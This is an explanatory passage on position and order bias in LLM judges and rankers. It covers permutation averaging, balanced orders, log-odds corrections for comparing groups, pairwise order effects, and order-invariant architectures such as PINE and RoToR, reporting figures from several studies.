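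Tang and colleagues tested shuffling the list and combining the resulting rankings on tasks with a known right order, such as sorting ten small sums by value. Kendall's tau between GPT-4's ranking and the correct one rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and GPT-3.5's rose from 0.64 to 0.75. On the sorting tasks, the combined ranking was generally better than the best of the 20 rankings it combined, because different shuffles led to different mistakes. RankVicuna, a model trained on shuffled lists, gained almost nothing from the method when it ranked search results.

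They also proved that the method finds the true ranking with enough shuffles, but the proof assumes that each ranking gets part of the order right and arranges the rest at random. A real model's mistakes may not be random, and if it wrongly puts B above A in most orders, more shuffles make the final ranking more likely to repeat that mistake.

A pure position effect can't make the combined ranking put a worse candidate, B, above a better one, A. For every order in which B beats A because of its slot, there is another with the two swapped, where A has both the better slot and the higher quality. A therefore wins at least half the comparisons across all the orders. If the combined ranking still puts B above A after many shuffles, the cause is probably the model's own judgement or an effect of neighbouring candidates.

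### New orders or just more calls?

Calling a model seven times could help even if the order never changed, because averaging also reduces random variation in its answers. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, separated this effect from the effect of changing the order. For each of 300 questions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick the most factually reliable of four candidate answers. With a single call, GPT-5.4 was right on 86.0% of the questions and Claude on 86.3%.

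Huang and colleagues then called each model several times, either with the same order every time or with different orders, and combined the results the same way in both cases. The table shows the accuracy.

| | 3 calls | 5 calls | 7 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, same order | 86.7% | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4, different orders | 89.3% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, same order | 86.0% | 87.0% | 86.7% |
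| Claude Sonnet 4.6, different orders | 87.0% | 87.7% | 88.0% |

Repeating the same order hardly helped, since repetition doesn't remove a bias that every call shares. Changing the order helped GPT-5.4. The evidence that it helped Claude is weaker, because the two methods differ by only four questions with seven calls.

The main results are higher, at 91.3% for GPT-5.4 and 89.7% for Claude, but they come from averaging three runs of the seven-order method, a total of 21 calls per question. Compared with one call, GPT-5.4 got 21 more questions right but got 5 wrong that it had got right before.

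The rule for combining the results made little difference. Huang and colleagues tried eight rules, including average scores alone, Borda points alone and a count of first places. Accuracy was always between 88.7% and 90.0% for GPT-5.4, and between 87.0% and 88.7% for Claude.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* made a similar comparison, but varied the order of the scores in a marking guide rather than the order of the candidates. Six open models judged each text ten times, using balanced rotations, random orders or one fixed order. Averages over the balanced rotations agreed better with human scores than averages over the fixed order in 8 of 12 tests, mainly for models with a strong position bias. But in 10 of the 12 tests they were statistically indistinguishable from averages over random orders, so with ten judgments per text, exact balance added little to random shuffling.

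### How many orders are enough?

Judgments from different random orders have independent errors, so the typical error in their average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. The first few orders therefore bring most of the benefit. If the judge in the worked example returned only rankings, a majority vote would choose the wrong winner 16% of the time with three random orders, 10% with five and 7% with seven.

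The experiments mostly agree:

| Task | Finding |
|---|---|
| Sorting and search results (Tang and colleagues) | 5 orders gave about two-thirds of the gain from 20 |
| Scores in a marking guide (*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*) | 3 orders gave about two-thirds of the gain from 10, and 5 gave about 85% |
| Factual reliability, GPT-5.4 (Huang and colleagues) | 3 orders gave the same gain as 7 |
| Factual reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Huang and colleagues) | 3 orders gave less than half the gain from 7 |

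Two orders can be enough when the judge's rankings are used only for training. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) used an LLM judge to train a model that writes short profiles of users. In one task, accuracy after training was 79.0% with one order per judgment, 80.9% with two, and 81.0% with three or four. Training averages over thousands of judgments, so the leftover noise in each one matters less than it would in a single decision about a job applicant.

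Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, found that disagreement between a model's rankings in two orders only weakly predicts disagreement in later orders. It is therefore a weak guide for a developer who wants to save money by trying two orders first and adding more only if the results disagree. Two 7-billion-parameter models each ranked lists of 20 films or short videos in eight orders. For each list, Du compared the disagreement between the first two rankings with the disagreement among four later ones.

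The correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.28. It rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 when the four rankings in the check included the first two, but largely because the same rankings were then on both sides of the comparison. Agreement between two rankings is therefore weak evidence that a third order would give the same result.

Du also directly tested the money-saving policy of reshuffling only the 10%, 25% or 50% of lists with the most disagreement. In 7 of 12 tests, another policy that used no more calls was at least as good on both measures of quality and better on at least one. Some of the alternatives picked the lists at random.

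Averaging over orders doesn't always improve the outcome a developer cares about. Du used a Borda count to combine the rankings from four orders of the list, then checked whether popular and less popular items each got a share of the top places that matched their relevance. For both models, averaging brought the shares closer to that target on films but moved them further from it on videos.

### Three shuffles, repeated selection and even exposure

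At the RecSys conference in 2026, Bito and colleagues compared several remedies on lists of 25 films or books. They had each model rank the list once as a baseline. One remedy combined the rankings from three shuffles by Borda count. Another, repeated selection, took the top candidate from the model's ranking, removed it from the list, shuffled the rest and repeated the process until every item had a place.

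The last remedy, STELLA, tries to correct for a model's bias toward certain slots. Before any real ranking, it puts known relevant items in every slot and records which slot the model picks. It then uses these records to interpret the model's choices. For example, if the model often picks the last slot regardless of what is there, STELLA treats that pick as weak evidence for the item. It repeats this for up to ten orders of the list and ranks the items by how likely each is to be the best.

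The table covers three small models and two datasets. The middle column gives the lowest and highest of the six values of Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between the rankings a method produces from different starting orders. The last column gives the average share of lists with at least one relevant item in the top five.

| Method | Calls per list | Kendall's tau | Relevant item in the top five |
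|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1 | 0.58–0.70 | 37.8% |
| Three shuffles | 3 | 0.72–0.80 | 38.1% |
| Repeated selection | 25 | 0.76–0.83 | 37.9% |
| STELLA | Up to 10, plus calibration | 0.06–0.12 | 40.5% |

When Llama-3.2-3B ranked films, three shuffles reduced the number of flipped pairs from about 55 out of 300 to 38, and repeated selection reduced it to 26. Neither method made the rankings much more or less relevant. A ranking can be consistent without being useful, as it would be if the model always sorted films alphabetically.

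STELLA gave items from every slot a nearly equal chance of reaching the top five in the setting where Bito and colleagues examined exposure. It also had the best hit rate for all three models on both datasets. Yet its rankings were by far the least consistent. With Llama-3.2-3B and films, about 132 of the 300 pairs flipped, while two unrelated rankings would differ on about 150.

Equal exposure across slots doesn't guarantee consistent rankings, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Random rankings would also give every slot the same exposure, but their tau would average zero. STELLA probably ranks most of the list erratically because it uses only the model's first choice in each order. Two films that the model never picks first are then separated mainly by the slots they happened to occupy.

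STELLA's calibration also requires many model calls. With 150 lists of 25 items, one relevant item in each list, and five repeats for every slot, it takes 18,750 calls before the method ranks anything. A developer who needs only a good top five, and has enough lists to rank to justify the calibration, might still prefer STELLA. It would be a poor choice for distinguishing candidates in the middle of a list, such as the twelfth and thirteenth job applicants.

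Comparing three shuffles with repeated selection isn't quite fair, because repeated selection uses eight times as many calls. Given a tau of 0.64 for single rankings, a standard formula for the reliability of averages predicts about 0.78 for three shuffles, a little above the 0.75 that Bito and colleagues measured, and about 0.92 for 25. Averaging 25 shuffles would therefore probably beat repeated selection's 0.83 with about the same number of calls. The shuffles could also run at the same time, whereas repeated selection has to finish each choice before making the next.

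Repeated selection does work better than a few shuffles when the list is long. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, tested an earlier version of the method with Llama 3.3 70B. For ten films, tau was 0.77 with repeated selection and 0.79 with three shuffles. For 30 films, it was 0.78 with repeated selection, 0.68 with three shuffles and 0.51 with neither method.

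The effect of repeated selection on relevance depended on the dataset. Each list contained at least three items that the user had rated, and the measure was the share of their three favourites that reached the top five. Repeated selection raised this share from 43% to 50% on lists of 30 films but lowered it from 53% to 44% on lists of 30 books. Choosing several items at a time takes fewer calls but makes the rankings somewhat less consistent. On lists of 20 films, choosing five at a time took four calls instead of 20, and tau fell from 0.75 to 0.67.

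### Finding the best candidate from accept-or-reject verdicts

In batch scoring, a developer can shuffle the list many times and count how often the judge accepts each candidate. Li and Ding used the log-odds model they had fitted to three commercial judges to examine what a developer can conclude from these acceptance rates.

For finding the best candidate, the simple average works. Li and Ding proved that, as the number of batches grows, the candidate with the highest acceptance rate is almost certain to be the best one, provided the top two are far enough apart. Some gap is necessary because each candidate has a slightly different set of predecessors, since none can follow itself. If β is the effect of a previous acceptance in log-odds, the gap between the top two acceptance rates is large enough when it exceeds

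|β| / (K × (1 − tanh(|β| / 4))²)

where tanh is a function that stays close to its input for small values. With Gemini 2.5 Flash's coefficient of −0.53, this comes to 2.3 percentage points for 30 candidates and 11.7 for six.

These figures are guarantees, and smaller gaps will often be enough. For a judge that tends to alternate, the error should even favour the best candidate, because its rivals sometimes follow it and are penalised for coming after an acceptance, while it can never follow itself.

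Li and Ding also tested whether Williams squares find the best candidate more often than random orders. They simulated six candidates, one slightly better than the other five, and two judges with the coefficients of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the share of 10,000 simulations in which the best candidate had the highest acceptance rate. Guessing would pick the best candidate 16.7% of the time.

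| Batches | Claude, random | Claude, Williams | Gemini, random | Gemini, Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46.7% | 47.9% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| 12 | 48.0% | 49.9% | 47.8% | 47.7% |
| 18 | 48.1% | 51.2% | 49.8% | 49.3% |

Accuracy barely increases down the table because Li and Ding shrank the best candidate's lead as they added batches, to keep the task equally hard.

The Williams square improved accuracy by 1.2 to 3.1 points for Claude and made no detectable difference for Gemini. This fits their position effects, since chance differences in how often each candidate goes first matter a lot with Claude and hardly at all with Gemini. The benefit should also shrink in longer lists, where each candidate goes first less often.

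Balanced orders take no extra computation, so they are worth using for short lists and small budgets. Fitting the log-odds model to randomly ordered batches worked about as well. For Claude, this method found the best candidate 49.6%, 51.3% and 50.9% of the time, and adding a Williams square did not consistently improve the results.

### Why averages can mislead when comparing groups

A developer may want to know which of two groups of candidates is better, such as the answers from two versions of a chatbot. Li and Ding showed that the obvious method, comparing the groups' average acceptance rates, can make the groups appear to differ in average quality when they don't, and that collecting more data makes this mistake more likely.

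The cause is the logistic function, which converts log-odds into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Its graph is S-shaped. Below 50% it gets steeper as quality rises, so a gain in quality adds more to the acceptance rate than an equal loss takes away. Above 50% it flattens out, so the reverse is true.

Consider two groups of two proposals each, ignoring order effects. In the first group, both proposals have log-odds of −0.5. In the second, one has log-odds of 1 and the other −2, so the average is also −0.5.

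| | Log-odds | Acceptance rates | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar group | −0.5 and −0.5 | 37.8% and 37.8% | 37.8% |
| Varied group | 1 and −2 | 73.1% and 11.9% | 42.5% |

The varied group looks almost five points better, although the average quality is the same. If both groups averaged +0.5 instead, the varied group would look worse. For groups A and B with equal average quality, and spreads that are roughly symmetrical, the bias is approximately

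½ × curvature × (spread of A² − spread of B²)

where the spread is the standard deviation of quality within the group, and the curvature says how sharply the curve bends at that average. The number of batches doesn't appear in the formula. More batches shrink the margin of error around the wrong answer but leave the answer where it is.

Li and Ding simulated this with two groups of 15 candidates that had equal average quality but very different spreads. They tested for a difference at the 5% level, so with a sound test they would wrongly find a difference about 5% of the time. With simple averages, the false positive rate rose from 18.1% with 30 batches to 54.9% with 150. At 150 batches, the more varied group had the higher average in 98.1% of the simulations.

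Balancing the orders with Williams squares instead of shuffling them randomly doesn't help. The varied group came out ahead in 98.5% of simulations with 150 batches. The error comes from averaging percentages, and it would remain even if the judge had no order effect.

The correction is to average on the log-odds scale. Li and Ding fit their model to all the individual verdicts, then compare the model's average quality values for the two groups. In the same simulations, the standard test based on the model gave false positives 3.8–5.5% of the time.

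The correction also detected real differences about as often as simple averages did. When one group was better by 0.4 in log-odds and the spreads were equal, both methods detected the difference in just over three-quarters of simulations with 30 batches and in nearly all with 90. The correction also kept false positives low when each simulated verdict depended on the previous three, as Claude's do, but the fitted model included only the previous one. With 150 batches, the false positive rate was 5.5% with the correction and 70.5% with simple averages.

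Whether the simple average is wrong depends on the question. In the table above, the judge would accept more proposals from the varied group, so a funder who wants to know which group will produce more acceptances should compare percentages. Li and Ding's "false positives" are errors only about average quality in log-odds, which is the more natural measure for comparing the typical quality of two chatbots.

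The corrected estimate also depends on assumptions. If the judge accepts a candidate in every batch, its estimated log-odds are not finite, because no finite value makes acceptance certain. The analyst therefore has to assume in advance that extreme qualities are unlikely, and the estimates for candidates with unanimous verdicts depend partly on that assumption.

Li and Ding tried both methods on a real comparison between two statistical techniques for finding related terms in research papers. Across 160 shuffled batches, the three judges marked 30 pairs of terms as meaningful or not. Only the newer technique had found 15 of the pairs, and only the older one had found the other 15. In an earlier evaluation, people had preferred the newer technique's results.

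| Judge | Simple averages | Log-odds model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Newer technique better | Newer technique better |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No clear difference | Newer technique better |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Older technique better | No clear difference |

The log-odds model agreed with the human evaluation for two judges and was inconclusive for the third, Gemini. Gemini marked 86% of the pairs as meaningful and was unanimous on 60% of them, so it gave little information about which technique was better. Simple averages of its verdicts still gave a confident answer, opposite to that of the human evaluation.

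That human evaluation is a weak standard, however, because it comes from the 2020 paper that introduced the newer technique, and Li is an author of both papers. The simulations are better evidence for the correction because the true answer is known.

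## Judging candidates alone or in pairs

Shuffling a list spreads the order effect across the candidates. Judging each candidate in a separate prompt prevents it, because the prompt contains no earlier candidates and no hint of later ones. Human judges can only approximate this. The Conversation's *Our psychological biases mean order matters when we judge items in sequence* suggests longer gaps between performances, and more time or slow-motion replays for judges, so that they compare less with earlier performances. But judges still remember earlier performances. Even expecting more performances made people avoid extreme marks in *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, which Unkelbach and Memmert would explain by a wish to leave room on the scale.

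### Marks without rivals

A model that judges one candidate at a time can't compare it with the rest of the field, and may give many candidates the same mark. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, measured this with 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, read each paper's title and abstract and gave it a mark from 1 to 10.

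The model placed 97% of the papers between 6 and 8, although the human reviewers' average scores ran from 1 to 10. It used only five different marks, and 87 papers tied for the highest, so the marks couldn't be used to pick a shortlist of 20. Those 87 were better than average, though. Human reviewers gave 61% of them a 6 or more, compared with 40% of all the papers.

One paper, on mapping the history of a research field, got a 1 from all three human reviewers and a 7 from the model. When the model marked it together with four randomly chosen papers, the paper got 5, 4 and 5 in three runs. In a group where the other four were about as weak, it got a 7 again. Huang and Zhou picked this paper to illustrate inflated marks, so it isn't typical, but it shows that marking papers together can bring the model's marks closer to the reviewers'.

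Marking papers in groups of five also brought back the order effect. Even though the groups and positions were random, papers nearer the top of the prompt tended to get higher marks (the correlation between position and mark was about −0.28).

The table shows how well each method's results correlated with the human scores. In the Elo method, named after the chess rating system, the model picked the better of two papers, and rating points moved from the loser to the winner. The Swiss tournament paired papers with similar records.

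| Method | Calls per paper | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 | 0.42 |
| Alone, with three earlier papers and their scores | 1 | 0.37 |
| Groups of five, average of three runs | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| Random pairs, Elo ratings | 5 | 0.41 |
| Pairs in a Swiss tournament | 4 | 0.08 |
| Alone, average of five runs | 5 | 0.48 |

Adding earlier papers to the prompt didn't help, although it resembles the preview that helped the handball coaches. The coaches saw the best and worst children, whereas the reference papers averaged about 5 and none scored above 8, so the model had no example of a 9 or 10.

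Single marks agreed with human reviewers more than Elo ratings from pairs did, once both methods rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers. With acceptance set at 6, Elo had rejected 66% of the papers that reviewers scored below 6, and single marks had rejected only 4%. Huang and Zhou then moved each method's cutoff to match the reviewers' rejection rate across all 8,655 submissions that authors hadn't withdrawn, using the average of three single marks for each paper. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.004 to 0.112 for single marks but only from 0.076 to 0.079 for Elo.

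The single marks had therefore put the papers in a reasonable order but placed nearly all of them above the cutoff. Moving the cutoff requires knowing how many papers to reject, which the organizers of a conference with a fixed number of places roughly know. Rejecting every paper would have been right more often than either method, so neither was good enough to rely on alone.

Single marks are also noisy. Two runs over all 11,513 scored submissions had an average rank correlation of just 0.36. Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise, and it breaks ties because the average of five whole-number marks can be a fraction. It doesn't lower marks that are too high in every run.

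The ranking of the methods may not hold for other models. With Llama 3.3 70B, single marks had no correlation with human scores, and no method's correlation exceeded 0.14.

### The order of the scores in the marking guide

A prompt for judging one candidate still contains a list if it describes each possible mark, from "Score 1" to "Score 5". The model then chooses an option much as it would in a multiple-choice test. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* rotated these descriptions so that each appeared equally often in every place, which means a model unaffected by order would choose each place 20% of the time. When marking summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the last 17% of the time and the first 28%.

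If every candidate gets the same marking guide, this bias doesn't favour anyone for going first or last. It can still change the ranking, because it shifts the marks of candidates on the border between two scores more than those of clear cases. When the researchers ranked four answers to each question by average mark, switching from one fixed order of scores to balanced orders changed the top answer on 15–41% of questions, depending on the model and dataset.

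Some of those changes may be broken ties rather than reversals. Ten judgments with the same prompt give nearly the same whole number each time, so two of the four answers can easily tie for the top score. Averaging over balanced orders produces fractional scores that separate them. This might help explain why the top answer changed on 21–38% of questions even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for any position.

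Telling the models to ignore the order hardly reduced the bias, and describing the scores in a paragraph instead of a list increased it by about a fifth. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by a third.

The order of the criteria also matters when one prompt asks for several marks. Moving a criterion changed its average mark by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. A developer can avoid this by asking about each criterion separately, but the judge may then agree less with people. In *PRIMEAPE*, separate prompts lowered agreement when judges had to explain their verdicts, and made almost no difference when judges gave only verdicts.

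### How strongly judges favour the first of two

Pairwise judging lets the model compare each candidate with another and limits order effects to two positions. *PRIMEAPE* measured the remaining bias with twelve judges, mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The net preference in the table counts a verdict for the first answer shown as +1, a verdict for the second as −1 and a tie as 0.

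| Judge | Net preference for the first slot | First slot won in both orders | Second slot won in both orders | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.16 | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |

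The weaker judges favoured the first slot, the strongest had almost no preference, and GPT-5 slightly favoured the second. Qwen3-32B had no net preference but changed its verdict about as often as GPT-4o-mini. Most of its changes were between a tie and a winner rather than from one winner to the other.

Averaged over the judges, the preference for the first slot was about 0.20 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, and less than 0.10 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. The English set included extra tasks and answers from older models, so its figure may not be due to language alone. The preference was stronger for relevance (0.20) than for naturalness (0.06).

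A newer model can still have a large order bias on another task. In *MEDit-Bench*, Ogata, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare short videos cut from the same footage, one by a professional editor and one by Gemini 3 Pro. The professional's version won 55.6% of comparisons when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. The model gave the same verdict 83–87% of the time when it repeated comparisons in the same order, so random variation doesn't explain the difference.

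Averaging the two orders gives the professionals 37.9% of the wins, but human viewers preferred the professional version 56.8% of the time. Balancing the order therefore did not make the judge agree with people. One possible reason is that a Gemini model was judging another Gemini model's work.

### Contradictory verdicts

The usual remedy is to judge each pair of candidates, A and B, in both orders and average the two verdicts. If A wins both times, it gets a full win. If each wins when listed first, they tie, with half a win each.

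Ogata and colleagues used a stricter rule for their main results, counting a win for the model's edit only if it won in both orders. This rule keeps position alone from creating a win, but it makes win rates hard to interpret. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good videos 90% of the time, and its two verdicts are independent. Each video then wins in both orders 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time, and the verdicts contradict each other the remaining 82% of the time. A developer who reported only the 9% would make an equally good video look far worse, so the contradictions need reporting as well.

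### Why averaging makes a judge look less sensitive

Averaging both orders removes the preference for a slot, but *OSCAR* proves that it also makes the judge appear to respond less to quality. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by an amount x. The judge has sensitivity s, and the first slot adds b to the log-odds of winning:

log-odds that A wins when shown first = s × x + b

log-odds that A wins when shown second = s × x − b

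When the two answers are equally good, x is zero and the judge picks the first with some probability p. Its net preference for the first slot is D = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Answer A wins with probability p in one order and 1 − p in the other, so averaging over the two orders gives one half and cancels the slot preference.

Now let A become slightly better. On the logistic curve, the slope at a probability p is p(1 − p), and it is the same at 1 − p. A's chance of winning therefore rises by s × p(1 − p) per unit of quality in both orders, and so does the average. To convert that rise back to log-odds at a probability of one half, divide it by ½ × ½:

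apparent sensitivity = 4p(1 − p) × s = (1 − D²) × s

With D = 0.8, the judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, and its apparent sensitivity is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 times its true sensitivity. Suppose an answer would win 62% of the time with an unbiased judge of the same true sensitivity. The biased judge prefers it 94% of the time when it comes first and 15% when it comes second, for an average of 55%.

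The loss occurs because both 90% and 10% lie on flat parts of the curve, where a small gain in quality changes the probability little. The formula is exact only for nearly equal answers, but some loss occurs whatever the gap in quality. A mild bias causes only a small loss. The video judge's net preference of about 0.35 would reduce its sensitivity by roughly an eighth.

Dropping the contradictory pairs causes the opposite error. If the two verdicts are independent, the log-odds that A won a pair with consistent verdicts are (s × x + b) + (s × x − b), or 2 × s × x. The position effect cancels, but the judge appears twice as sensitive as it is. In the example above, only a fifth of the pairs would remain, and A would win 73% of them.

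Both methods still rank the better answer higher, so with one judge and enough data the distortion should not change the ranking. It matters more when a developer uses sensitivity to decide which judges to trust or how much weight to give each. *OSCAR* addresses this by recording which answer came first and estimating each judge's position effect together with its sensitivity.

The formula closely predicted how much sensitivity real judges lost. Among 15 judges with usable estimates, the correlation between predicted and observed loss was 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. When the researchers averaged both orders, the typical judge kept 93% of its sensitivity, but Llama-4-Scout kept only 54%.

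On three of four datasets, adding a position term changed which three judges looked least sensitive. On one of them, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th to 15th of 20 judges. But the correction doesn't make every biased judge useful. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer in more than 99% of judgments, and its estimated sensitivity was still zero after the correction.

On MT-Bench, the position term moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 but only slightly improved predictions of individual human votes. Position can distort the chatbots' scores most when some chatbots appear first more often than others, and balancing the order in which they appear removes most of that distortion.

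### Calls and circular preferences

Judging every pair in both orders takes K × (K − 1) calls for K candidates. That is 870 calls for 30 candidates and 53,592 for the 232 conference papers, while marking each paper once takes 232. Using pairs only to settle the 87-way tie would still take 7,482 calls, while marking each of those papers four more times would take 348.

Huang and Zhou limited the number of calls by drawing 1,160 random pairs, about 4% of the total, and making one call for each. A paper's rating then depends partly on which papers it is randomly paired with. When they rated all the submissions, the ratings after 15 comparisons per paper correlated at only 0.81 with those after 25, even though the 25 included the first 15.

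Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. This can't happen with marks given to each candidate alone, because a candidate with an 8 always ranks above one with a 7. Huang and Zhou cite *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), as evidence that LLM judges have circular preferences.

Position bias alone can make pairwise results circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. This happens if the judge always picks the candidate shown first and the prompts show A before B, B before C and C before A. Judging each pair in both orders turns these wins into ties.

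Other circles come from weighing several criteria. Suppose the judge prefers whichever candidate is better on two of these three:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A | B | C |
| Accuracy | B | C | A |
| Originality | C | A | B |

Candidate A can beat B on clarity and originality, while B beats C on clarity and accuracy, and C beats A on accuracy and originality. Such disagreement between criteria isn't rare. In 10.2% of comparisons in *PRIMEAPE*, human annotators preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on a different criterion.

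Elo ratings make such a circle look like a ranking, and the ranking depends on the order of the comparisons. With Huang and Zhou's settings and equal starting ratings, if A beats B, then B beats C, then C beats A, A ends 1.5 points below its starting rating, B ends 0.7 above and C ends 0.8 above. If the same results arrive in the order B beats C, C beats A, A beats B, B finishes last instead.

Fitting one score per candidate to all the results at once, as *OSCAR* does, avoids this dependence on order. If the three wins are equally clear, the candidates get equal scores, which is a fair summary of the evidence. More calls won't produce a winner if the judge really has circular preferences, so the developer has to decide which criterion matters most and ask the judge about that one.

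## Models built so that order cannot matter

Averaging over orders means asking an unchanged model the same question many times. Researchers have also rebuilt models so that a single call gives the same verdicts whatever order the candidates are listed in. Human juries have no equivalent remedy, because jurors must hear pianists one after another.

A function is permutation-invariant if reordering its inputs never changes the result. A sum is the simplest example: 7 + 6 + 9 and 9 + 7 + 6 both give 22. If the first number counted double, the two orders would give 29 and 31, so that function would not be invariant. In symbols, for every permutation π:

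f(x_π(1), …, x_π(K)) = f(x₁, …, x_K)

A sum can also make a complicated function invariant. Amit (2026), in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, cites a 2017 design called Deep Sets, which puts every item through the same function h and then combines the results in a way that ignores order:

f(x₁, …, x_K) = g(h(x₁) + … + h(x_K))

A judge has to return a score for each candidate, not one total. Each candidate should keep the same score when the list is reordered, a property called equivariance. For example, a judge could score candidates by their distance from the field's average. If three candidates have qualities of 7, 6 and 9, the average is 7.33, and the candidate with a quality of 7 scores −0.33 wherever it appears in the list. Any ranking based on such scores is permutation-invariant.

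### Every verdict or only the average

Rebuilding a model's computation so that order cannot matter guarantees the same verdict for every ordering of a list, apart from rounding errors. Training on shuffled lists only makes a model depend less on order, and doesn't guarantee that its verdict on a new list will be unaffected. An even weaker property is that no position has an advantage on average. STELLA came close to this with films, but its rankings still changed almost completely from one shuffle to the next.

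Liusie and colleagues tested a correction that multiplies the probability of each answer label by a fixed number, chosen so that the model favours no label on average. They measured how much the model's answer probabilities differed between two orders, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-2-7B on reading comprehension questions, the correction reduced this difference only from 0.67 to 0.58, and accuracy rose from 61.2% to 61.9%. Averaging each question over all its orders raised accuracy to 68.3%. Most of the order effect evidently varied from question to question, so one fixed correction could not remove it.

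The correction worked better when FlanT5-11B compared summaries for coherence. It cut the difference between orders from 0.42 to 0.16 and raised accuracy from 61.6% to 67.2%, close to the 68.9% from averaging both orders.

### Comparing candidates in both directions

An invariant model has to change both causal attention and position encoding, the two parts that respond to order. Wang and colleagues designed a method called PINE that does this without any retraining. It works as follows:

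1. Each candidate can draw on all the others, including later ones. Within a candidate, each word still draws only on earlier words, because word order carries meaning.
2. For each candidate, PINE calculates how much attention it pays to every rival when the position encoding is switched off.
3. PINE then assigns new positions from that candidate's point of view. The candidate itself goes last, the rival with the most attention goes just before it, and the rival with the least goes furthest away.
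4. The words after the list, including the model's answer, get their own arrangement of the candidates in the same way. PINE repeats all this in every layer of the model.

Suppose the prompt contains résumés A, B and C, and the model's attention from A to B is stronger than from A to C. When the model processes A, it arranges the résumés as C, B, A. It may use a different arrangement when it processes B. Since these arrangements depend only on the résumés' contents, shuffling the résumés in the prompt doesn't change them.

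The proof goes layer by layer. The vectors that enter the first layer don't depend on the order of the candidates. If the vectors entering a layer don't depend on the order, neither do the attention values, the new positions or the vectors that leave the layer. The final output therefore can't depend on the order.

Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two answers. The table shows accuracy on the benchmark's reasoning questions for the six largest models they tested. The first two columns of figures come from the ordinary model, and the third is their average.

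| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | With PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 69.0% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 91.3% |

Wang and colleagues report larger gains, such as 8.1 points for Llama-3-8B, because they compare PINE with a run that placed the better answer at random. Llama-3-8B scored 65.3% in that run, lower than with the better answer in either fixed place, although random placement should give a result near the average of the two. Measured against that average, PINE gained about 3.5 points instead of 7 on reasoning questions across all nine models, and less than one point on the whole benchmark.

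PINE took about twice as long as the ordinary model to judge two answers, roughly the time needed to judge the pair in both orders. With Llama-3-8B, PINE scored 66.7% on the whole benchmark and averaging over orders scored 65.9%, so the two methods are about equally good for pairs. PINE had a clearer lead on reasoning questions, at 73.4% against 69.0%.

With 20 documents in the prompt, PINE took about eight times as long as the ordinary model, although Wang and colleagues had not optimised their code. Its accuracy was 2.0 points below the ordinary model's average, but with 10 documents it was 1.2 points above.

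### A fixed order inside the model

PINE's guarantee can fail on a real computer. In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found that the 16-bit numbers models commonly use are too coarse to separate many of the attention values PINE sorts by. A set of 30 documents had only 17.3 distinct values on average. When two documents tie, their original order in the prompt may decide which goes first.

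RoToR, an alternative to PINE, sorts the candidates once, for example alphabetically, and treats the sorted list as a circle. With candidates A, B, C and D, the model arranges them as C, D, A, B when it processes B, so that B comes last. Two candidates tie in the sort only if their texts are identical. With 30 documents, RoToR ran in 43% less time than PINE. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 59% of questions correctly with RoToR and 54% with PINE. Without either method, the model scored between 52% and 56%, depending on where the right document was in the list.

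The choice of fixed order still has a small effect on the result. Sorting the 30 documents in reverse alphabetical order lowered accuracy from about 59% to 58%. So a model can favour some slots and still be invariant, as long as the same candidate always gets the same slot.

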